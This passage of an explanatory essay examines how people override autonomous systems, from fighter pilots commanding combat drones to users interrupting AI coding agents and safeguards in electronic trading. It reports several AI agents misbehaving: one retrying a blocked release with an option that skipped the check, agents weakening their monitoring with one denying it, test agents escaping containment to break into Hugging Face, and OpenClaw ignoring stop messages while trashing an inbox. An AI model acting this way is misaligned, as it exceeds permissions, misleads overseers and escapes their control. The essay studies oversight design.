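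This division could make a good override possible. In February 2026, a Fury flew to the test area under flight autonomy, ran a set of tests under Hivemind, then switched to Anduril's mission software and repeated them. If an aircraft can change its mission software in the air, it should also be able to drop that software and continue under flight autonomy alone. A pilot who distrusted the drone's tactics could then stop them without having to fly the drone, and the drone would have something close to the safe state that McDaniel's rules require. But this works only if the order reaches a part of the drone that the faulty software does not control.

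The table sets the two arrangements side by side, using the parts of the intervention time from the previous section.

| Part of the intervention time | Safety pilot in the X-62A | F-22 pilot commanding a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees and feels every movement of the aircraft | Relies on a display, unless the drone is in sight |
| Understanding | Watches the aircraft they are sitting in | Has to keep track of the drone and fly the F-22 |
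| Deciding | Chooses whether to take over | Also has to choose what the drone should do instead |
| Moving | Works a switch in the cockpit | Finds and enters a command |
| Signal delay | Almost none | The drone's report has to reach the pilot and the order has to reach the drone |
| Stopping | Flies the aircraft by hand | Waits for the drone's software to carry out the order |

### The trouble with tablets

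A tablet lacks the advantage of hands-on controls because the pilot has to let go of a grip, look down and search for the right symbol. If the command is several screens deep, the tablet also breaks McDaniel's rule that a critical override should take a single action.

Managers at both companies that build these interfaces have expressed doubts about them. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, tried a tablet in a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons, while thinking about where the drone was and what it would do next. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, Skunk Works, said that people in the Air Force disagreed about the best way to control drones but agreed that a touch screen might be the quickest way to start experimenting, though it "may not be the end state".

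Steve Fino, a former F-15 pilot working on drone control at Raytheon, told TWZ in 2022 that a tablet was less than ideal because pilots don't want another thing to look at. But he and a colleague explained that giving a pilot a tablet is faster and easier than changing the software that runs the fighter's own displays and weapons. That is a strong reason to use tablets during testing, when the set of commands may change from one flight to the next, but a much weaker one once the commands have settled and pilots have to use them in combat.

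Putting commands on the grips would solve only one of the two problems in Atwood's complaint. Pilots could keep their hands in place and look down less, but they would still have to keep a second aircraft in mind, which would probably take longer than moving a finger.

Voice control is one alternative. Fino thought it would be fairly easy because pilots already talk to human wingmen in set phrases from a tactics manual, so the software needs to recognise only a small vocabulary. He expected trouble when a pilot gets excited in a dogfight and uses the wrong words, or when communications are poor, and these are the moments when an override is most urgent.

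A helmet display could show each drone's position and next move while the pilot looks outside. This would help the pilot notice and understand what the drones are doing, but the pilot would still need a way to give orders. A team at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida studied pilot workload by flying an F-15E and an F-16 with two XQ-58 drones in a simulated long-range fight, then recommended ways to display the drones' planned actions.

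The grips are too crowded for a full menu of drone commands, but a single stop command would be easier to fit. With one switch, the pilot could order every drone to drop its task and fly a safe holding pattern, without first having to select the right one. But this would also interrupt drones that were working properly.

Orders and overrides could therefore use different controls. A tablet may be good enough to send a drone on patrol but too slow to stop one that is flying toward another aircraft.

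Lockheed Martin instead favoured having pilots give fewer orders. According to TWZ, the company wanted in 2022 to build drones that would mostly direct themselves and involve the pilot only when certain tactical questions needed an answer. This would cut the workload that Atwood complained about, but the pilot would know less about each drone when something went wrong.

### When the link is slow, jammed or lost

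Every override in the second arrangement must travel by radio. Distance adds almost no delay if the signal goes directly from the fighter to the drone, since radio waves cover 50 km in less than a fifth of a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from processing, relays and message queues. A satellite link from a distant command centre adds much more delay.

*Cockpit or Command Center*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, favours having the pilot command the drones when a mission needs quick adjustments, provided that the pilot has fast links and well-designed software. It favours the command centre when a mission needs many aircraft to work toward one goal. In its example, F-35s and their drones are hunting enemy fighters when the command centre learns that a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away is about to be attacked. The centre sends the drones to defend it, and the F-35s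 continue at greater risk.

If both the pilot and the command centre can give orders, the drone needs a rule for whose orders to follow. It would need an equivalent of the two-seat F-16's selector and light that still works if either the pilot or the command centre loses contact.

Jamming can make an override unreliable without blocking it completely. A stop order may need several attempts, and the pilot may not know whether the drone received it. An acknowledgement from the drone helps, but if jamming blocks that too, the pilot can't tell whether the drone has stopped or never got the order. An enemy might also send false orders, a danger that Air Force officials acknowledged at the 2026 conference covered by Aerospace America. The link therefore has to reject false orders without delaying genuine ones.

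Once the link is gone, the drone can follow only the instructions it already has. Military drones normally carry a plan for this, such as circling at a safe height or flying home. People write the plan in advance, so nobody has to react in time, but they have to guess what the situation will be. Circling can be the wrong choice if the drone is over an enemy missile battery.

Designers also have to decide how long the drone waits before it follows the plan. At 480 knots, a drone that waits ten seconds flies about 2.5 km without supervision. A shorter wait reduces that distance, but brief interference would then interrupt missions repeatedly, and crews might lengthen the wait or turn the feature off. Auto GCAS engineers similarly had to balance protecting pilots against annoying them.

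Whether a drone can still fire after losing its link to the pilot depends on whether the pilot is in or on the loop. With a pilot in the loop, the drone needs approval for each shot, so it does not fire without a link. With a pilot on the loop, the drone may fire unless the pilot objects, so losing the link makes it fully autonomous because the pilot can no longer stop it.

An approval given just before the link fails falls between these cases. The pilot may have approved an attack on an aircraft that then turns out to be friendly, with no way to withdraw the approval. To limit this danger, approvals could expire after a few seconds or apply only to one target in one area.

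### Who approves a shot

Officials at the conference said that the CCA programme currently requires human approval for weapons use. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command said that the software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the weapon's release. Maj. Trent McMullen, whose team at Eglin flies the XQ-58s, said the team also requires AI agents to request permission before simulated shots. This lets pilots practise the procedure with the software before a mistake can kill anyone.

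In July 2026 the Air Force carried out the first live-fire test of a CCA, in which a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile (曾, 2026, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*). Under the practice Borger describes, a person would have had to authorise that shot. Approval before launch matters more here than a stop button, because stopping the drone afterwards would not bring the missile back.

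Borger cited Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, as requiring humans to remain in control of lethal decisions, but its text is less strict. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not that a person approve every shot. It permits weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, although most of these need a special review by senior officials before development and again before use. The approvals that Borger and McMullen describe are therefore stricter than the directive requires, and the Air Force could relax them without violating it.

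The directive is more specific about stopping a weapon. It requires the Pentagon to be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. Operators need clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and feedback on what the system is doing, much as McDaniel proposed for cockpits. A weapon must also stay within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask for further instructions, though a drone without a communications link can only break off.

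The directive's definition of weapons that attack on their own under supervision requires that operators be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. This is close to requiring that operators be able to intervene within the time available.

Approving each shot avoids that race, but the pilot's judgement depends on the information available, as the Patriot operators found in 2003. A pilot who sees a target only through the drone's sensors has little basis for overruling the drone. Frequent requests also limit the time for each decision. Fino described a programme in which one pilot controlled four drones. If each drone needed a decision every 30 seconds, the pilot would get a request every 7.5 seconds on average while flying a fighter in combat. The pilot would still approve each shot, but with less than half the 20 seconds that the Israeli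 officer spent on each of Lavender's targets.

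## Can people stop AI agents that work in software in time?

A person can usually prevent a software agent from taking its next step, but this often doesn't stop what the agent has already started. A pilot who wants to stop a drone has to reach only one aircraft, while a software agent may have a command running on a remote server, a test program running in the background and several other agents working on parts of the same task. Pressing one key may stop only some of these.

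### What each control stops

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing software. It reads and edits files and runs commands in a terminal, and the user can interrupt it by pressing Escape. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, this stops the current response or command partway and keeps the work done so far, so the user can redirect the agent.

Escape doesn't reach everything. Claude Code can start "subagents", further agents that each do part of a task, and leave them running in the background. To stop those, the user presses Ctrl+X and then Ctrl+K, and has to do it twice within three seconds. Ordinary commands, such as a web server or a long test, can also run in the background, and Claude Code cleans them up when the user exits the program. Typing a command is usually no faster, because Claude Code holds most commands until the agent has finished its turn, as Anthropic explains.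 (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

It may be too late to cancel even a command running in the foreground. For example, if an agent is publishing software to a public site, pressing Escape after the site has accepted the upload only stops the agent from waiting for the reply.

An approval prompt avoids this race because the agent waits for the user's answer. But refusing one request doesn't end the task. GitHub says that when a user presses Escape to refuse a request in Copilot CLI, another terminal coding agent, the agent carries on without the tool it asked for. It may then look for another way to do the same thing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose command to release new software failed a safety check. The agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

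With an agent that works in a web browser, the user may be able to take over the mouse and keyboard, much as a safety pilot takes the stick. As a last resort, the user can revoke the passwords and access keys the agent uses, or shut down the machine it runs on. These last two controls take longer to reach, but they work even if the agent doesn't respond to commands.

| Control | What stops at once | What can continue |
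|---|---|---|
| Interrupt key | The current response or command | Background commands, other agents, and anything a server has already accepted |
| Refusing a request | The action the agent asked to take | The rest of the task, including other routes to the same result |
| Taking over the browser | The agent's clicks and typing there | Orders already placed, and work outside the browser |
| Cutting off credentials | New requests that need them | Requests already accepted, and access through other accounts |
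| Shutting down the machine | Every process on that machine | Jobs the agent started on other machines |

Unlike aircraft, software can be restored to an earlier state. Claude Code saves the state of the user's files before each prompt and can restore it, but only for edits the agent makes with its own editing tools. Anthropic warns that rewinding doesn't undo changes made by terminal commands or most edits by subagents. Copilot CLI has a similar feature, but it doesn't save files larger than 10 MB, and it saves nothing from a turn in which the agent changed more than 500 files. The feature therefore can't undo the kind of damage a user would most want to reverse, such as an agent wrongly rewriting 600 files in one turn.

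Neither feature can recall an email. Copilot CLI users also can't be sure whether a rewind will keep their own later edits, because GitHub's instructions are contradictory. According to one passage, those edits stay in place, but according to a warning further down, rewinding reverts them.

### Two coding agents on the cockpit checklist

The table scores Claude Code and Copilot CLI on the eight questions drawn from McDaniel's rules and the trim-knob accident. The scores are based on the makers' documentation, so "unclear" means that the documentation doesn't answer the question.

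| Question | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user override it whenever it acts? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the control in reach, and does one action work? | Partly: one key for the current work, a repeated key sequence for background agents | Partly: one press of Ctrl+C, but only if no further prompts are waiting |
| Does it acknowledge the override at once? | Unclear | Partly: the first press of Escape brings up a reminder |
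| Can the user see later what is stopped? | Partly: a task list and a short recap show progress | Unclear |
| Do its overrides work alike? | No | No |
| Does it show the time left before a delayed action? | Doesn't apply: no countdown | Doesn't apply: no countdown |
| Does it stay in a safe state? | Partly: it keeps unfinished work | Partly: it completes a file it is writing and drops the remaining changes |
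| What does an accidental press do? | Interrupts the work, which the user can resume | Little with Escape, but two quick presses of Ctrl+C can close the session |

In both products, one control has several jobs, the same fault that AGARD and McCloy found in crowded control grips. In Copilot CLI, pressing Escape can refuse a request, close a window, or show a reminder about cancelling or rewinding, depending on what the program is doing. Ctrl+C is meant to be the hard stop, but if the user has queued more prompts, each press removes one of those first. With three prompts waiting, the user has to press it four times to stop the agent.

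GitHub has protected Escape against accidental presses by requiring a second press within half a second. That is easy for someone who already knows to press twice, but a new user will press once and read "Esc again to cancel" before pressing again. Just reacting to a signal takes about half the time allowed, so the new user may well miss the deadline and have to start over.

Switching between the two products adds the danger that McCloy and colleagues called negative transfer. One press of Escape stops Claude Code but not Copilot CLI, so a user who is used to Claude Code may press it once in Copilot CLI and look away while the agent keeps running.

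Software agents have an advantage over aircraft because they can usually stop in a safe state. An agent that stops halfway through renaming a function in 40 files leaves a program that won't run, but the program can sit on a laptop overnight without getting worse. If an F-16 loses its autopilot at 200 feet, the pilot has about a second to respond. The advantage disappears when the agent is working on a system in use, for example moving customer records between live databases.

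### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, couldn't stop an AI agent from clearing out her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. Hers ran on a Mac mini, and she was messaging it from her phone.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot. Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to "compact" the conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle at once. It replaced the older part with a summary that left out her instruction.

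The agent then began moving every email older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. Yue wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". She later told the agent that it had stopped only once she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

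Yue noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent within about a minute. She then lost at least another minute, plus the time the run took, because her stop command had no effect, so reacting faster would not have solved the problem. The agent searched for emails in batches of 20. If it had cleared one batch every five seconds, it would have removed 240 emails a minute.

It isn't certain how much she lost. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* describes a deletion, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. All the reports are based on Yue's own posts. Her agent was moving emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

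Two separate safeguards failed. The first was the requirement for her consent. On McDaniel's scale she had asked for level 6, at which the system proposes an action and waits for approval. A cockpit system has that wait built in, but hers was only an instruction in a conversation, and it was lost when the software shortened the conversation.

The second was the stop command. OpenClaw ends an agent's run when it receives certain phrases, and it seems that none of Yue's messages was on the list. The release notes for a test version numbered 24 February, the day after her post, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases, though they don't mention her by name (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase still has to be the whole message. "Stop" works, according to OpenClaw, but "Stop, those are my tax records" would presumably go to the model as an ordinary message. People in a hurry don't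 always use the listed words. Fino had the same worry about fighter pilots giving voice commands to drones during a dogfight.

OpenClaw now does better than either coding agent in one respect. A single "/stop" message from the user ends the current run, clears any waiting messages and stops the other agents that the run has started. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the reply tells the user how many agents were stopped, which is the kind of acknowledgement McDaniel's Rule 4 calls for.

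A later change could make it harder for users to stop an agent. Since version 2026.9.2, "eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart", according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026). This is convenient after a power cut, but people also restart a machine when nothing else has stopped the agent. The notes don't specify whether a task the user stopped on purpose is eligible. If it is, a restart is only a held override, which ends as soon as the machine comes back on.

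Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", but Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests a different reading. Yue's job is to keep AI systems doing what people want, she gave a clear instruction, and she tried to stop the agent within a minute of asking what it was doing. If an expert can do all that and still fail, warning other users to be more careful won't help much.

### An autopilot doesn't interpret its orders

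When a pilot squeezes the paddle switch, the autopilot disconnects without having to interpret the command. An AI agent that receives a stop order as text has to interpret it, using the same model that is making the mistake. This is the main difference between an agent and the automatic systems in a cockpit.

Ordinary instructions can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic keeps a log of such cases among its own staff. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a software project). The agent deleted copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In both cases the agent was trying to help, and the error did not require a slip of the user's hand.

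An agent's account of its own behaviour can also be wrong. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them, and that one had then falsely denied it. The faulty sensor on the 737 MAX also misled people, but it produced a wrong number, which a pilot could compare with the reading from the sensor on the other side. An agent can produce a plausible explanation, and the user often has nothing to check it against. After Yue stopped her agent, it apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but the promise was only text and did nothing to prevent a repeat.

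To have real control over an agent, a person must be able to pause it, redirect it, stop it and reverse what it has done, and the agent must not be able to tamper with any of these controls. The software around the model can suspend it, end its processes or restore saved files without relying on the model. Redirecting does rely on the model, because it has to interpret the new instruction. In an emergency it is therefore safer to stop the agent first and explain afterwards, whereas Yue was trying to do everything by message.

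### How often people step in

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents. The figures cover only its own products, and Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who are probably better than most people at spotting a dangerous command.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. As people gained experience, they moved from being in the loop, where they approved each action, to being on the loop, where they supervised the agent and could interrupt it. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 5% of turns when they were new and about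 9% when they were experienced.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but the reasons people gave the agent for interrupting were mostly about steering its work, not about danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how often an interruption prevented harm or came too late.

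Whether anyone watches an agent also depends on how long it works. Half of all turns last under about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Few people will watch a terminal for that long, and McDaniel's examples from airliners suggest that those who try won't do it well.

People do not have to react in time if the agent stops itself to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But these pauses protect the user only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, and Yue's agent evidently saw nothing to ask about.

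Most actions leave room for a late override. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged 0.8% of them, or one in 125, irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that acts every five seconds would do something irreversible about every ten minutes. Most of those actions will be what the user wanted, but an interrupt key is nearly useless for the few that aren't, because the harm is done within about a second of the agent's decision. The 0.8% is a rough figure because Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements and couldn't see everything its customers' systems did afterwards.

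### What approval prompts catch

Approval prompts are supposed to cover those cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, compared with the company's earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a user who read every prompt closely might also approve 97%, and the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most testers approved the command even though they weren't under the wartime pressure the Patriot crews faced when they confirmed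 a wrong target.

Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. If every prompt in this experiment had gone to both the software and a person, the person would have stopped only about 5% of what the software let through.

This comparison calls for caution because the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and because Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic also reported that an earlier version of auto mode did worse, letting through 17% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52 real cases. The company concluded that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees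 that people stop paying attention to repeated prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the software and wants more independent tests.

People examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, but only 3% of prompts for individual actions. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and they have an opinion on what the agent should do. They may be asked to approve a particular command fifty times in an afternoon, and each time they have to judge a line of code. Approving a plan can't catch a bad command that the plan doesn't mention, but it may be a better use of the user's limited attention.

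On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users on those plans who keep the default are now on the loop rather than in it. Judging by the experiment, many of them were only formally in the loop before. But they have lost the pause in which an attentive user could step in, so the interrupt key matters more.

### Stepping in without switching off

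People tend to switch off safeguards that annoy them and then forget about them. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes this happening with the automatic brakes meant to prevent trucks from rear-ending other vehicles. The system may brake without any danger when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers turn it off at such places and don't always remember to turn it on again.

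Herrmann's solution is a button that suspends the system for a set time. The system stays active in the background, then takes over again and signals that it has done so. He calls the ability to step in like this "intervenability", and he distinguishes it from an emergency stop:

- An **emergency stop** ends the process. Someone has to restart it, which may be slow and expensive, so people hesitate to use it and may let a bad process run on instead.
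- An **intervention** changes what the system does for a limited time or in a single case. It ends by itself or at a touch, and the system's normal settings stay as they were.

He gives automatic parking as an example. A driver who sees small children coming can halt the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over tree roots, the driver can steer for a moment, or tell the system to keep a greater distance just this time. The driver can do any of these things without turning off the parking system or changing how it parks in the future.

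Suspending an agent for a set time is close to the held override in an F-16, except that it ends when a timer runs out instead of when the pilot releases the switch. It is just as poorly suited to a faulty system. Yue needed a latched override, because after a five-minute suspension her agent would have gone back to emptying her inbox.

The idea may be more useful for approvals than for stops. Claude Code users who tire of prompts can click "don't ask again" or turn the prompts off, and 62% have done one or the other for terminal commands, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Like the truck drivers, these users have made a lasting change to deal with a temporary annoyance. Under Herrmann's approach, an exemption would cover the current task or the next half hour and then expire. The user would get the same relief without having to remember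 to restore the prompts.

Herrmann also wants the system to record interventions, because a person who keeps making the same one has found a setting that should be changed permanently. If a user interrupts an agent every day to keep it out of the same folder, it is better to remove the agent's access to that folder. He acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, so no experiments show how well people would use one. His argument rests on examples, but Anthropic's figures on disabled prompts suggest that the problem he describes is common.

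### Who may stop an agent, and who pays?

The best-known law requiring an override is the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 14, people must be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the system must then halt in a safe state. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. "High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring, credit and policing, so the rule usually wouldn't cover an agent that sorts someone's email.

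Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October, according to The Next Web, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Copilot CLI, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, meets that standard only loosely when the user has to press Ctrl+C four times to stop it.

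The phrase "an authorised person" does not specify who that is. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the law has concentrated on the stop button and neglected the questions of who may press it, on what evidence, and who is responsible if nobody does or if someone presses it without good reason. He surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

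He illustrates the problem with an escalator, which has about the simplest override there is. Anyone may press the red button, and nobody needs training to see why. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and two pulled at him briefly before moving on. None of them pressed the marked button beside them, though there was plenty of time at the start. The man died ten days later.

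Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents in which AI caused harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly the technical means to do so in cases of AI agents and physical harm, and mostly the legal authority in cases of harm to people's finances or to public information. The 80% figure probably exaggerates how rarely people step in, because a failure that someone stops early may never enter an incident database. Two AI models classified the cases using rules that Perez fixed in advance.

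The people who notice an agent causing harm may have no connection to the people running it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were meant to stay inside a closed environment. They got onto the internet, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own computers but had no way to stop the agents themselves. OpenAI could have stopped them, but until it traced the intrusion it didn't know that it needed to.

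Stopping too much can also do harm. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, after someone had demonstrated a way around their safeguards. The company argued that the weakness was narrow and already known. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Full access returned only on 1 July, so American customers, whom the order didn't target, lost access for up to 19 days.

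Perez says lawmakers have to settle who is responsible for a wrongful stop, and US law hasn't done so. A wrongful stop can do serious damage even inside one company. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes on about 2,000 computing units, as well as jobs that were training AI models on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked it. An employee who ended the same jobs because they wrongly suspected a runaway agent would cause the damage that auto mode prevented.

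Holding that employee responsible for the losses would make the next one wait to be sure, and they might then act too late. But if nobody were responsible, people could stop a rival's or colleague's agents on a whim. One way to divide the risk would be to protect anyone who stops an agent in good faith and can point to what they saw, and leave the losses with the organisation that runs the agent. That organisation is also the one that can reduce the losses, by building agents that save their work and are easy to restart.

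## What can protect against actions too fast for a person to stop?

A person can't stop an action that does harm in a tenth of a second, but can decide beforehand whether the system may take it. Designers can also slow an action down or make it reversible. Electronic trading has used such measures the longest because, years before AI agents existed, trading firms' computers were already sending orders faster than anyone could read them.

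These measures help in different ways when people have too little time to intervene. With a preset limit, the software blocks the action, so nobody has to react. A delay before an action takes effect gives people more time to stop it. A cap on rate or amount reduces the harm done while people work out what is wrong. Making an action reversible delays the point at which its harm becomes permanent. An automatic stop halts the system without waiting for a person, who can then take as long as needed to decide whether to restart it.

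### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong.

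Knight's order router took each customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could still run but would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

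In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a software flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and the flag still switched it on at the eighth server.

- **8:01 am:** An internal system began sending staff emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
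- **9:30 am:** The market opened. Seven servers worked correctly, while the eighth kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw a large position building up.
- **Over the next 45 minutes:** Engineers searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.
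- **About 10:15 am:** The orders stopped. From 212 customer orders, the router had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't own.

The router made about 1,500 trades a second, but the staff's reaction speed was not the main problem. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second. If someone had disconnected the router after 2.72 seconds, drivers' average response time in the take-over studies, the loss would have been about half a million dollars. Even after five minutes, it would have been about $50 million.

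The staff noticed the trouble quickly but couldn't work out what it was. The unwanted shares went into an account that also held positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, didn't display the account's limit and gave no automatic alert. Knight also had no procedure for when engineers should disconnect a faulty system. The router handled at least 1% of all US share trading, so switching it off was a drastic step without instructions.

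### Limits that nobody has to enforce

Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but no software enforced it. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would probably have stopped the router almost at once. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $140,000. The limit would also have worked on a slower fault, because it depends on the size of the position rather than on anyone's reaction time.

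Preset limits also block actions that are correct but unusual. A tight limit may force a broker to refuse a genuine large order, while a loose limit lets more harm through. During the 2010 flash crash, described below, the main American share index fell by just under 10%. The market had a rule for halting all trading, but at that time of day it required a fall of 20%, so trading continued.

A limit can also fail to cover the orders that cause the harm. Knight had a control that rejected orders priced too far from the market, but it didn't apply to orders received before the opening that were meant for the opening auction. All 212 orders were of that kind. The firm had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders for different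 reasons.

People may loosen a limit and forget to tighten it again, much as they may forget that an override is latched. FINRA's *Market Access*, a list of inspection findings from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, cites firms with no rules for changing their limits during the day or restoring them afterwards.

### Caps on rate and amount

A rate cap limits how many wrong actions a system can take before a person steps in, though it doesn't prevent the first one. Knight lost an average of $115 per trade, so at ten trades a second it would have lost about $3 million in the same 45 minutes. But a router that handles 1% of US share trading has to work faster than that.

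Capping the amount would have been much easier. If a customer orders 1,000 shares, the router should never buy more than 1,000. The old counter had enforced this cap, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a cap is easy to set because the task already specifies the number. Similarly, a coding agent that has to rename a function in 40 files could be required to stop and ask before changing a 41st.

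A cap on each action doesn't protect against a large number of small ones. In 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) limited a single order for its main share-index future to 2,000 contracts, but it also used credit controls to catch traders who kept sending maximum-size orders. Knight's router sent millions of small orders, so a cap on the size of each would have prevented little of the damage.

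### The five-second pause

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. At the worst point, the CME's software halted trading for five seconds in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks an index of 500 large American companies. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, explained to Congress how the halt worked (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010).

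The pause was meant to interrupt a chain of "stop orders", which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. At 2:45:27 pm in New York, the E-mini was trading just under 1,070 points. Sellers took it to 1,062, which set off a stop order for 150 contracts. That sale took the price to 1,058.25 and set off another stop order, which took it to 1,056. The exchange's software found that stop orders would move the price by more than six points, so it paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still cancel or change orders and enter new ones with a stated price. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

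Five seconds is less than twice the average time a driver needed to take over a car, so few people can have used the pause to work out what was happening. It probably helped mainly by giving other trading programs, and traders already watching, time to offer to buy before the next stop order was triggered. A short delay can therefore be useful even when no person understands the problem in time.

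Duffy credited the pause with helping the recovery. The best evidence for this is that the E-mini stopped falling, while shares, which had no such mechanism, fell further. But his company ran the mechanism, and by his own account new buyers had begun to absorb the selling just before the pause. The pause may have broken the chain of stop orders, but it did not bring back all the buyers. *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*, a report by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, says the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

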